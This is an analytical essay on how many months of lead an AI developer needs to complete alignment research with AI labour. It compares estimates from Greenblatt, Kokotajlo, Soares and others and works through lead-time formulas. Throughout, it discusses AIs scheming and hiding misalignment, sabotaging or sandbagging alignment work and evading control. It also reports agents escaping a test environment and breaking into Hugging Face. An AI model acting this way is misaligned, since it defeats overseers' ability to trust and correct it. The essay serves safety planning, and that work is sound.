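# How much lead an AI developer needs to finish alignment work with AI researchers

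## The question: months needed against months available

AI alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and checking that they do. Researchers have no agreed method for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform the best people at almost every intellectual task. Several plans for reaching superintelligence safely give much of the alignment work to AIs. In these plans, the leading developer raises capabilities until its AIs can do research, then stops raising them and has those AIs work on alignment, trying to finish before a rival catches up. The plan fails if the work takes more months than the developer has before that happens.

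Part of this is already company policy. In February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe a growing role for AIs in their published safety plans. A developer gives up fairly little by using AIs for safety work, but it could lose its place at the front if it halts capabilities research to do that work.

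### Why stop at AIs that can do research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, which people may have to do quickly. He describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable AIs help build more capable ones. In the second, people safely use capable AIs to get better at handling the next, more capable ones. If the first loop speeds up sharply while safety work is still limited by the pace of a small number of human researchers, they will probably run out of time.

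Carlsmith therefore aims at an intermediate target, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which is AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could also do the research. Humans may be able to build the MVP but need its help to align a superintelligence. This approach assumes that some amount of expert-level research would be enough. Carlsmith allows that it might not be, in which case people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains in software.

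The developer has to stop capabilities work as well as automate alignment work. The same AIs can do both, and they may be better at capabilities research, so if the developer accelerated both at once, capabilities could advance faster than alignment. Much capabilities research can be checked by seeing whether a measured score went up. Some alignment research is ordinary experimental science, but some is conceptual, and Carlsmith points out that people can do little to check a conceptual answer except think about it.

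The automated research window is the period in which AIs can do much of the alignment research but humans still direct and check it. How much research a developer can do in a month of that window depends on the research multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI labour than without it. The multiplier can describe labour or progress, and the two differ greatly. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 essay from a nonprofit that works on the risk of misaligned AI, suggests that AIs no more capable than top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. That figure describes labour, and a project that includes a six-month training run still takes at least six months, however fast the AIs think. A developer also has to pay for the labour, and Carlsmith worries about companies that have capable AI researchers but still fail because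 they commit too little computing power, money or staff to the work.

### Why a rival's approach sets the deadline

If one developer pauses, others can continue. A less careful company that reaches the same capability and keeps going may build the system the leader paused to avoid, and the leader will have no stronger AIs to respond with. Redwood Research calls dangers from outside the project exogenous risks, and thinks handling them roughly requires staying ahead of rivals, either by slowing them down or by continuing to advance.

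A developer's lead, or its rival's lag, is the calendar time before the rival reaches the capability the developer has now. The leader keeps its lead while it moves as fast as the rival, and uses it up when it pauses or slows capabilities work to spend the time on safety. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both companies make one month of progress per month. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader continues at half speed, the gap closes by half a month each month and the rival catches up in a year. Either way, the leader gives up six months of progress. The leader has less time if the rival speeds up, as it may well do once its own AIs can help with research.

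Usable lead is the part of a developer's lead that it could spend on alignment before a rival overtakes it. It is smaller than the full lead, partly because humans must leave time for the AIs that take over the work from them. Redwood Research guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, but puts a question mark after the 90%. On that guess, a developer with a three-month lead has about two months for humans and AIs to work together before the AIs take over.

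A leading developer could extend the deadline by publishing its alignment methods, so that its rival's systems also become safer, or by pressing governments to slow everyone down. Redwood Research expects AIs to help gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. A developer that falls behind has not necessarily failed, if whoever passes it adopts what it learned. But the developer can't count on that, because a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to skip methods that slow it down.

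This time is meant to reduce takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AIs end up in control instead of humans. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) compared five situations with progressively less institutional support for safety. He put takeover risk at 7% in the most favourable and 75% in the least, where almost nobody works on the problem. These are one researcher's judgements, and the situations differ in more than time, so the estimates can't be used to calculate how much each month of delay reduces the risk.

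### Three things called "finishing"

An estimate in months means little until its author specifies what the developer would have at the end. People who talk about finishing alignment work, or solving alignment, can mean at least three different results:

- one generation of AIs that is trustworthy enough for handoff;
- a method that keeps working all the way up to superintelligence;
- evidence strong enough to convince people outside the company.

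Handoff is the point at which humans let AIs manage the development and alignment of their successors. Redwood Research uses the word for handing over to AIs that do virtually all of the work on their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Carlsmith uses it more narrowly, for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in keeping automated alignment research safe and good. He stresses that AIs could do expert-level research without a handoff, with people still evaluating the results and stepping in when they see a problem.

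Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. He compares handing over decisions to having a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier's mind. In principle, AIs could make all the important decisions while safeguards still prevented them from seizing power. Kokotajlo finds this hard to picture in practice, so he takes a handover of decisions as strong evidence that people are already relying on the AIs' good intentions.

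According to Redwood Research, a handoff can go well only if the AIs are not scheming, meaning hiding their aims from their developers in order to pursue them later. The AIs must also do honest, competent work on problems where nobody can check the answer, such as anticipating new safety failures or choosing a strategy with almost no feedback. They need not be perfect, because Redwood Research hopes that AIs that start out sufficiently aligned, wise and competent will build successors that are more so, with flaws shrinking from one generation to the next. The essay calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach. If it does not exist, humans could still defer to AIs on many tasks, but could not leave them to manage the development of their own successors.

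A method that scales to superintelligence is a much larger result. Trustworthy AIs may well lack one at handoff, and finding it would then be a large part of the work they inherit. Redwood Research expresses the remaining work as a tax, defined as the effort needed to keep AIs trustworthy at some level of capability as a fraction of the effort needed to reach that capability. The tax could be negligible if researchers found scalable methods before handoff, or it could be ten times the capabilities effort. It can also be expressed in calendar time, as the lead AIs would need to get safely from handoff to a point where they can easily stabilise the situation or where rapid software progress ends. An estimate of the months needed to reach handoff doesn't include this time.

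Convincing outsiders that a system is safe is a separate requirement, because a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it. One way to convince them is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by tests and analysis, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Redwood Research would ideally like developers to make something like a safety case before each increase in capability, but thinks this is unlikely. It expects developers to guess, from the information they have at the time, how much of their lead to use before handoff and how much to leave for afterwards.

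Anthropic described a looser standard on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025. Its researchers would audit a system with many methods in parallel, rewind part of the training if they found signs of misalignment, and try again until they had a system that "appears, as best we can tell, to be well aligned". That might satisfy the people who ran the audits, but a regulator, or a foreign government that suspects the company of wanting to resume, would probably ask for more evidence and want time to examine it. Six months could therefore be far too short to persuade them, even if it is long enough for the developer to trust its own AIs with the next step.

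Failure can also produce useful evidence. Under Anthropic's procedure, if attempts keep failing in consistent ways, the researchers change plans and try to explain why the problem looks intractable. Carlsmith likewise values automated research partly because it can produce evidence of danger, which could give other developers and governments a reason to slow down. A developer that uses up its whole lead without making anything safe might still have achieved something useful, provided that others believe what it reports.

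### When to stop

A developer with a limited lead has to choose the capability level at which to stop and use it. Continuing doesn't use up the lead as long as the developer keeps pace with its rival, so the main drawback of stopping later is the added danger.

Stopping early is safer, but it leaves the developer with weaker AI researchers. Redwood Research expects less capable AIs to be less likely to scheme, easier for people to oversee on any given task, and worse at seizing power if they try. They are also easier to control, meaning that monitoring and restrictions are more likely to hold even if the AIs try to get round them. But they need more direction from humans and may be poor at the conceptual work that nobody can check, so each month of lead produces less alignment progress.

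Stopping later gives the developer faster and better AI researchers, which can also study systems closer to the ones people are worried about. But the developer then has to train AIs that may already be dangerous and rely on them for the research. Carlsmith warns that scheming AIs could sabotage alignment work or deliberately do worse research than they could. If that happens, the developer could use up its entire lead on findings it cannot trust.

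The extra speed may also be hard to use. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if people check everything the AIs do, the research slows down, and if they don't, they give the AIs the power to take over. Once human review is the slowest step, a more capable AI researcher mostly adds to the work waiting for review.

Redwood Research proposes deferring to AIs only a little above the minimum handoff capability, the lowest general capability at which AIs, if aligned, could take over the work. AIs at that level would already be very fast, and their first tasks would include deciding whether anyone should build more capable ones. Nobody knows where that level is. One open question is whether the AIs would need to learn new skills as well as the best human experts do. Redwood Research tentatively thinks not, since AIs can make up for slower learning with more data. If they did need to, they would probably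 be far beyond human ability in most fields by the time they could learn that well, because they train on so much more data than any person sees. Developers would then lose the safer option of stopping at roughly expert level.

Researchers' estimates of the time needed range from a few months to a decade, while measured gaps between the leading US developers, and between US and Chinese models, are mostly under a year. A leader acting alone might have enough time if the shortest estimates are right, but if the longest are right, no measured lead is nearly long enough, and rivals would have to agree to slow down together to gain the time needed. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about how hard alignment is, and partly because they mean different things by finishing it and accept different levels of takeover risk.

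## How many months researchers and companies say the work needs

Few researchers have said outright how many months alignment work needs. More often they estimate how much time a developer or government might get, and how likely disaster would be with that much time.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt, who is chief scientist at Redwood Research, built his October 2025 comparison around political will, meaning how much governments and company leaders are prepared to give up for safety. More political will generally brings more time:

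- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for heavy investment in safety, while AI capabilities rise slowly and under control.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work.
- Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment and aims for a quick handoff, even if the result is "janky".
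- Under Plan D, the company has little interest in slowing down. A small internal team with limited computing power tries to get useful safety research out of the AIs and prepares for a handoff that is plausibly safe.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody works on the problem, and the people who do care about it should concentrate on raising political will.

Greenblatt's ranges are the time available under each plan, so they don't imply that alignment takes nine months or ten years. He indicates how much time the work needs only through the takeover risk he gives each plan. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of an AI safety think tank, reports that Greenblatt put this risk at about 45% for Plan D, between 7% for Plan A and 75% for Plan E. The essay describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures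 in place. Ten years could be enough for someone who would accept Plan A's 7% risk, but not for someone who wants the risk below 1%.

The plans also differ in where the time comes from. In Plan A the rivals slow down together, so the ten years are not a lead over anyone. *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt and others published with the AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses the same letters for its plans. In its Plan B, the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain a buffer. Only Plan C relies on a lead that a company already has, so only its two to nine months can be compared directly with measured gaps between developers.

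Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer. That makes sense if Plan A is unlikely. According to the summary of 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, *AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Greenblatt's percentages are one researcher's forecasts of takeover risk, and nobody has been able to score a forecast of that kind. He has a good record on nearer questions, which events settle within a year or so. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, notes that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025.

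### How much of the difference comes from time

Moving from Plan D to Plan A, which adds ten years, lowers Greenblatt's estimate by 38 percentage points, from 45% to 7%. Moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers it by 30 points, and the main change is that a small team starts working on the problem. The company doesn't give up any of its lead under Plan D or Plan E. So on Greenblatt's numbers, a little effort inside a company that keeps racing lowers the estimate by nearly as much as all the differences between Plan D and Plan A combined.

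A company could have a six-month lead over its nearest rival under either Plan C or Plan D. It would spend those months on safety under Plan C and mostly continue development under Plan D. The size of its lead therefore doesn't show which plan it is following.

Greenblatt has also nearly tripled his estimate of the risk under Plan A. The essay on political will reports that his figures for AI 2040 are about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D, and adds that the larger reduction would require a near-ideal Plan A. The delay is still about ten years, since AI 2040 moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. His estimate apparently rose because he now allows for governments carrying out the plan less well. (Kokotajlo's figure for total catastrophe under Plan A is roughly 15%.) If the other parts of Plan A do no harm, the ten years alone can account for at most 26 of the 45 points of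 risk in Plan D, and probably fewer.

The other parts could matter a great deal. Plan A would require developers to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, which Kokotajlo expects to improve safety research and make dangerous practices easier to spot. A year of alignment work under those rules might produce more than a year in which one company works in secret. It is therefore hard to derive a value per month from Greenblatt's figures, since a month under Plan A isn't equivalent to a month under Plan C.

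Companies also haven't done a good deal of the work they already know how to do. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites ratings by SaferAI, which grades companies' safety practices. Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 35%, while a company that adopted every best practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used to think resolving misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, might remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

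If Shlegeris is right, the first few months of extra time could be much more valuable than the months that follow, because a developer would use them for measures that people already know how to implement. The extra time only helps a company that wants to implement those measures, and such a company could start some of the work before it has a lead. The essay gives an example of a failure that more time would not obviously have prevented. Anthropic accidentally trained models, more than once, against their chain of thought, the written reasoning that overseers read for signs of misbehaviour. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence.

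A long delay can also be worth less than it looks. The world's stock of AI chips keeps growing during a slowdown, and Kokotajlo warns that if the agreement collapsed, the rivals might resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. They would then cover the final stretch to superintelligence faster than if nobody had slowed down. AI 2040 proposes arranging for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal fails. Without some such arrangement, a collapse after five years of slowdown could leave researchers with fewer months at the most dangerous stage, though they would still have what they learned in those five years.

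### Kokotajlo's estimate of more than a year

Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote AI 2040, told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that a few months are probably not enough to solve alignment and that the work will probably take more than a year. He thinks people could probably solve it with enough time, but he expects even a decade would not be enough if only humans did the research.

His estimate covers the total delay, compared with going at maximum speed, on the way to a superintelligence that shares human values, not only the work before handoff. He expects developers to have to stop several times to reassess and perhaps restart some training runs with a different architecture. There might be several changes of paradigm before superintelligence, with several training runs in each. A developer that had to stop four times, for four months each, would need a lead of sixteen months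 over a rival that never stopped.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked why developers couldn't just fix problems as they appeared. She gave the example of OpenAI's agents escaping a test environment and breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI would presumably learn from that and make a repeat much less likely. Kokotajlo replied that some failures stay hidden until it is too late. A capable AI that understands its situation might realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer has to. Engineers could study the Hugging Face break-in because it was visible, but they get no such feedback from a whole class of the most dangerous failures, and they can't run a quick test to see whether one has occurred.

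He also expects safety measures to add time directly, as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car. If an alignment method uses extra computing power, for example, the training run may have to last longer. He suspects that a developer moving at full speed cannot build an aligned superintelligence. If so, some delay would be unavoidable even if every experiment succeeded the first time.

His remaining argument, which is closer to an appeal to common sense, is that making a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values is a deep unsolved problem, and most things take more than three months. This is fairly weak evidence, because past projects ran at the speed of human researchers, and the people who hope for a short timetable claim that AI labour will be much faster. The argument about hidden failures doesn't have this weakness, because faster researchers still need some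 way to find out that they are wrong.

Kokotajlo expects AI labour to help a lot, but his estimate is still in years. He finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could work out the rest in a few years. This assumes that people build them within a decade and that they are in fact aligned and aren't deceiving anyone.

Under the alignment strategy in Plan A, developers would first build strong control systems, in which independently trained AIs monitor one another and adversarial teams keep testing the defences. They would then use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to create expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every possible situation. Vast numbers of these AIs would then do alignment research to produce systems that people can understand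 much better or even prove safe. Redwood Research would consider handing off much of this later work to the honest expert-level AIs around the time they arrive. Kokotajlo's estimate of "more than a year" includes the later work, so his disagreement with people who estimate months is partly about when the work counts as finished.

If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. A single company can't pause indefinitely while a rival is catching up. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AIs will have fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028, and overall, he thinks people won't solve these problems in time.

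### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher first, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Carlsmith later described a similar approach.

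Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team that month, about ten months after announcing it. So nobody learned whether four years would have been enough. The four years were a target, and may have reflected when OpenAI needed an answer as much as how long it expected the research to take, since its announcement also said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade. But they included time to build the automated researcher, starting from the models of 2023, a step that most of the shorter estimates leave out.

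### The case for two months

The shortest estimate assumes a favourable starting position, in which a developer has AIs that are better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, but not much more capable than that. It also assumes the AIs are aligned well enough to try hard to do good work on open-ended questions where nobody can check the answer. The argument is that such AIs could do an enormous amount of alignment research before the developer's rivals, or its own next systems, became a problem.

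Suppose the AIs supply 3 million years of expert labour per calendar year, and each works 50 times as fast as a person. That is equivalent to 60,000 AIs running at once. If the developer assigns a fifth of them, or 12,000, to alignment, then in two months it gets roughly as much work as 12,000 top experts would produce in eight years. In six months it gets as much as they would produce in 25 years.

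These inputs are very uncertain guesses, but moderate changes to them don't change the result much. At 30 times human speed, close to the figure Redwood Research suggested for expert-level AIs, each AI still does five years of work in two months. Speed matters as well as headcount because large teams often waste effort when some steps have to follow others. At 50 times human speed, each AI can do the equivalent of eight years of such sequential work in the same two months.

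The developer doesn't have to pause in this version. The other four fifths of the AI labour goes to improving capabilities, which makes the alignment researchers more productive. If the researchers became five times as productive and remained aligned, another two months would produce the equivalent of about 42 more years of work from 12,000 experts. From this starting point, things could go wrong only if capabilities rose too fast for the labour to be used, alignment was extremely difficult, or the research depended much more on computing power than on thinking.

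When many AIs work quickly, little computing power is available for each year's worth of research they do. This hardly affects theoretical work but could delay experiments on large models, so the total time would depend on how many of those experiments the research needs.

The split of labour may also be a problem, because the calculation gives capabilities four times as much labour as alignment. If making the next generation of AIs safe takes as much work as building it, alignment will fall steadily behind. The developer could then move more of its AIs to alignment or stop capabilities work, but either choice would slow it down and start to use up its lead. It might well do this on the advice of trustworthy AIs, which could recommend a different split or propose ways to gain time.

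A more basic difficulty is that the two months begin only once the AIs are trustworthy. The calculation assumes that AIs will do honest work on questions nobody can check, but getting them to do so is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. If that step took six months, the whole job would take eight. Supporters of the argument can reply that the problem is still smaller, because humans would only have to align AIs of roughly human ability, which lack the most frightening properties of a superintelligence, and could make several attempts using ordinary experiments. But a sceptic has no reason to accept that methods that work on today's models will also work on AIs able to do the hardest parts of alignment research.

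Kokotajlo's billion AIs, working at 100 times human speed, would do 100 billion years of work in one calendar year. The two-month calculation needs about 100,000 years of work in total, a million times less. Kokotajlo was speaking loosely in an interview and the numbers aren't meant to be exact, but no plausible adjustment closes a gap that large. He and the optimists mainly disagree about what the labour can achieve and how people would know it had succeeded. A better estimate of the research multiplier wouldn't settle that.

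### Soares's objection: more work could lead to the wrong answer

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence with current methods, doubts that even ten years of alignment work with AIs would succeed. In a response to Plan A that thezvi quotes, he says humans working with AIs are "likely to converge on wrong answers". He thinks the correct answer is probably that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods and that developers should back off, but he expects people to push ahead anyway.

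Soares was talking about a slow international plan, but if he is right, the two-month version is even less likely to work. A large research effort can make mistakes that more work doesn't correct. People mostly judge conceptual answers by whether they seem convincing. If training has rewarded the AIs for convincing people, another six months may produce better arguments for the same mistake and leave the researchers more confident in it.

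Supporters of the two-month argument can partly answer this. They assume the AIs do honest work on questions nobody can check, so those AIs should report it if they conclude that the whole approach is hopeless. Soares's prediction about wrong answers therefore challenges that assumption more than the arithmetic. His other prediction still stands even if the AIs are perfectly honest, because a company that has spent most of its lead, with a rival a month behind, has strong reasons to look for a second opinion when its AIs advise it to stop.

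Soares still sees some value in the time. He calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, under which governments shut down superintelligence development. AI 2040 expresses sympathy for Plan S but calls it unstable and hard to get agreement on. Plan A also permits an indefinite pause if alignment stays unsolved, which narrows the disagreement. The two sides differ over how likely the research is to succeed and whether governments would recognise a failure and act on it.

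The objection that the alignment work would fail anyway is a bigger problem, though, for a company acting alone. It may have time for several months of research, but it would lose its lead if it stopped for good while its rivals continued. thezvi, who wants people to take Plan A seriously, considers the objection strong and a matter for healthy debate.

### The chance of success for each amount of lead

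All of these people would presumably agree that success is uncertain at any number of months, so it would be more useful to know how the probability of success changes as a developer uses more of its lead. A company that has already used four months needs to know how much a fifth would add, which it can't work out from a single figure for the whole job.

The views above differ greatly on how extra time changes the chance of success. The two-month argument implies that the chance climbs steeply in the first few months after the developer has trustworthy AIs. On Kokotajlo's view, it stays low for the first year and rises over the following years. On Soares's view, it hardly rises with current methods, and extra time helps mainly by giving people a chance to notice this and stop. A six-month lead would be valuable in the first case and might make little difference in the other two.

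The capability level at which the developer spends its time also matters. For Plan C, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* favours accepting some risk of losing control of earlier AIs so that there is more time to make the handoff safe. So a curve for a developer that pauses early could look quite different from one for a developer that waits.

Some researchers who favour Plan A have been trying to survey people whose judgement they respect about how likely alignment is to succeed for different amounts of lead spent. No results seem to be public. Even good survey results would be a collection of opinions, and the answers would be comparable only if respondents assumed the same meaning of "success" and the same starting point. The existing estimates don't meet that condition, as the table below shows.

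| Who and when | Time | What the developer is aiming for | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 4 years, as a target | Solutions to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | The team first builds a human-level automated alignment researcher |
| Greenblatt, Plan A, October 2025 | About 10 years available | A slow, controlled rise to more capable AI | Strong international cooperation |
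| Greenblatt, Plan B, October 2025 | 1–3 years available | Progress on focused safety work | The US government secures the lead |
| Greenblatt, Plan C, October 2025 | 2–9 months available | A quick and possibly rough handoff | The leading company spends its own lead |
| Greenblatt, Plan D, October 2025 | No stated lead for safety work | A plausibly safe handoff | A small team has limited computing power |
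| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | 10 years of delay | Aligned superintelligence in 2040 | The United States and China slow down together |
| Kokotajlo, speaking to 80,000 Hours, July 2026 | Probably more than a year; perhaps a few years after aligned AI researchers exist | Aligned superintelligence | For the few years, a billion aligned AIs think at 100 times human speed |
| The two-month argument | 2 months | A very large amount of alignment research | Trustworthy expert-level AIs exist from the first day |
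| Soares, quoted by thezvi, July 2026 | No number | A correct answer, which may be to stop | Humans and AIs work together using modern methods |

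## Calculating the time from research speed and unaccelerated work

Instead of guessing a total, a developer can start from how long the alignment work would take at today's pace and work out how much of it AI labour would shorten. Call the total W months. Within it are s months of unaccelerated work, which more AI labour doesn't shorten: long training runs, experiments that take a fixed time, and checks that people insist on doing themselves. The other W − s months go m times faster, where m is the safety research multiplier and applies to labour. The developer also keeps a reserve of r months for the AIs that take over at handoff. Adding the three parts gives

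lead needed = s + (W − s)/m + r

For example, a 12-month job with 2 unaccelerated months, a multiplier of 5 and a reserve of 1 month would need a lead of 2 + 10/5 + 1 = 5 months.

This calculation assumes that the research speed multiplier stays constant, which is reasonable only if the developer has stopped raising capabilities. It also assumes that accelerated and unaccelerated work happen one after the other, and that the job has a definite end, which real alignment work may not have.

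### From AI research speed to safety research speed

Nobody can yet measure m for AIs at the level where a developer would stop. The alignment roadmap for AI 2040, which Greenblatt wrote with a colleague, therefore starts from the speed of AI research and development (AI R&D) as a whole. AIs speed up AI R&D labour by a factor of 3 early in the period it covers, and by a factor of 15 by the time they outdo the best human programmers. Greenblatt expects safety research to go about 3 times as fast as today, on average, between those two points.

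In one version of the estimate, he takes the safety multiplier to be the AI R&D multiplier raised to the power 0.6. An exponent of 1 would mean safety research speeds up as much as AI R&D, and an exponent of 0 would mean it doesn't speed up at all. With 0.6, AI R&D multipliers of 3 and 15 give safety multipliers of about 1.9 and 5.1. Their geometric mean is about 3.1, close to his average of 3. But the exponent and the average are both his own judgements, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right. He and his co-author call the roadmap a very rough draft.

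The exponent also implies that safety falls further behind as AIs improve. Each tenfold rise in the AI R&D multiplier raises the safety multiplier only about fourfold. When AI R&D labour goes 100 times faster, safety labour goes about 16 times faster, so a developer that pursued both would complete more than six months' worth of ordinary AI R&D labour for each month's worth of safety labour. Greenblatt expects the real gap at such speeds to be slightly wider, because people will have trouble getting the AIs' best work out of them and keeping them under control.

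### A worked example

Suppose the alignment work would take 36 months at today's pace and the developer keeps a reserve of 1 month. These numbers are illustrative, and the 36 months is not a published estimate. The table gives the lead needed if either 2 or 6 of the 36 months are unaccelerated.

| AI R&D multiplier (labour) | Safety research multiplier (labour) | Lead needed with 2 unaccelerated months | Lead needed with 6 unaccelerated months |
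|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | About 21 months | About 23 months |
| 15 | 5.1 | About 10 months | About 13 months |
| 100 | 15.8 | About 5 months | About 9 months |

The last row is optimistic because it uses the 0.6 exponent at a speed where Greenblatt expects safety to lag further. With a safety multiplier of 10 instead of 15.8, the developer would need about 6 months if 2 months of work were unaccelerated, or 10 months if 6 were.

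Which row applies depends on how fast AI research is going when the developer stops. Greenblatt's co-author, who says he is pretty uncertain, gives an 80% chance that the AI R&D multiplier will be between 5 and 100 at the minimum handoff capability. With 2 unaccelerated months, that range corresponds to a required lead of from 16 months down to 5. Whether a developer with a lead of nine or ten months has time to finish can therefore depend on the multiplier alone.

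The lead needed can't fall below s + r, however fast the AIs become. That minimum is 3 months in one column and 7 in the other. In the bottom row, safety labour is 15.8 times faster, but the whole 36-month job is done only 8.7 times faster with 2 unaccelerated months, and 4.6 times faster with 6.

At high multipliers, a month of unaccelerated work adds far more to the lead needed than a month of ordinary work. An extra year of ordinary work adds about six months in the top row but less than one month in the bottom row. An extra unaccelerated month adds about half a month in the top row and nearly a full month in the bottom row. So once AIs are very fast, developers would gain most from shortening training runs, needing fewer of them and finding quicker ways to check results. One failed attempt could add more time than a large error in the estimate of total research. If each attempt includes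 two months of training and checking, a developer that succeeds on the third attempt has six months of unaccelerated work, even if the AIs need only days to decide what to try next.

The total amount of work still matters if alignment is very hard. If the work would take people 30 years, the developer would need about 26 months in the bottom row, even with only 2 months of unaccelerated work. The case for two months effectively depends on assuming both a very high multiplier and almost no unaccelerated work, and someone can accept the first assumption but reject the second.

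One way a developer can reduce the lead it needs is to overlap the work, so that AIs do other research during training runs. With perfect overlap, the time before handoff is the longer of the two parts instead of their sum. In the middle row with 6 unaccelerated months, this would cut the lead needed from 13 months to 7. Real projects won't achieve perfect overlap, because researchers often need the result of one run before they know what to do next. But a well-organised developer would probably need less than 13 months.

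The developer can also do more of the work before it pauses, while it is keeping pace with its rival. If it spends six months before the pause on safety research at Greenblatt's average of 3 times today's speed, it completes 18 of the 36 months' work. In the middle row, with 2 unaccelerated months still to come, it then needs a lead of about 6 months instead of 10. This works only for research it can do on earlier models. If the main dangers appear only at the capability level where it pauses, much of that work may need repeating.

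Using real numbers in place of the example's also risks counting delays twice. If a developer measures its multiplier by how much faster whole safety projects finish, the multiplier already reflects the time spent on training runs and human checking, so adding s would count that time again. Greenblatt's average of 3 may include some of these delays, in which case the table somewhat overstates the lead needed.

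The input a developer could come closest to measuring is s, because the developer knows how long its own training runs and reviews take, though not how many the work will need. W, the exponent and the reserve are guesses. Experiments have begun to test what AIs can do in alignment research, but they use today's models and mostly problems with a measurable score, so they can't determine m for the future models that would do the work.

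### Whether safety research will speed up less

Greenblatt's exponent is below 1 mainly because safety results are hard to check. AIs are easiest to train on tasks with a clear score, so ordinary training is likely to make them better at capabilities research before safety research. They are already good at writing invalid philosophical arguments that look valid, and they may learn to seek approval instead of doing good research. Their work could therefore be of little use even if they aren't scheming.

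The field is also small and its concepts are unsettled. Researchers disagree about what to align AIs to, and about which experiments on today's models are informative about later ones. Choosing a worthwhile experiment takes judgement, and AIs have fewer good examples to learn this from than they do for programming or ordinary machine learning. Some important experiments are also too dangerous to run. For example, the most direct way to test whether an AI behaves well only while it is weak would be to give it enough power to take over.

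Developers could narrow this gap by training AIs on hard conceptual problems in other fields. They might have an AI rediscover known results in physics or economics, or have it design a rocket without any testing and then check whether the rocket flies. This might teach the AI a general skill of careful reasoning that it could apply to alignment. But the same training would probably also make the AI better at capabilities research, so a developer that did this before stopping might raise both multipliers.

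Safety research may also speed up more than capabilities research because it uses less computing power per unit of labour, and AIs multiply labour without multiplying the supply of chips. Suppose AIs make capabilities labour 15 times faster and safety labour only 5 times faster, but capabilities researchers spend 30% of a project waiting for computations and safety researchers spend 10%. The capabilities project then goes about 2.9 times faster and the safety project about 3.6 times faster. The percentages are invented, but they show that safety research can speed up more even if AIs multiply its labour less. The advantage would be larger for purely theoretical research.

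Some safety tasks may also be easier to automate because they are short, but that is uncertain. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* models whether AIs will automate safety research or capabilities research first. Its author spent about a week on it and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The author suggests that safety researchers start building tools to automate their own work, and that companies give safety research preferential access to their AIs. Both steps would help under most assumptions, and both would raise m without requiring a more capable model.

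### How long it is worth waiting

A developer may never reach a point where the work is clearly finished. If each extra month removes a little more risk, the developer has to decide when the reduction no longer justifies the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled that decision from the point of view of people alive today. In his models, waiting does some harm even if no rival exists, because people keep dying of illnesses and old age that an aligned superintelligence might cure.

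Bostrom's basic model counts remaining years of life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well, which is the average if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence might also kill everyone, and each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction of that risk. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. This is why Bostrom's waits are often short even when the danger is large.

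When waiting is possible, the best delay in years is

(1/k) × ln[p(h₀ + k)/(h₀ − h₁)]

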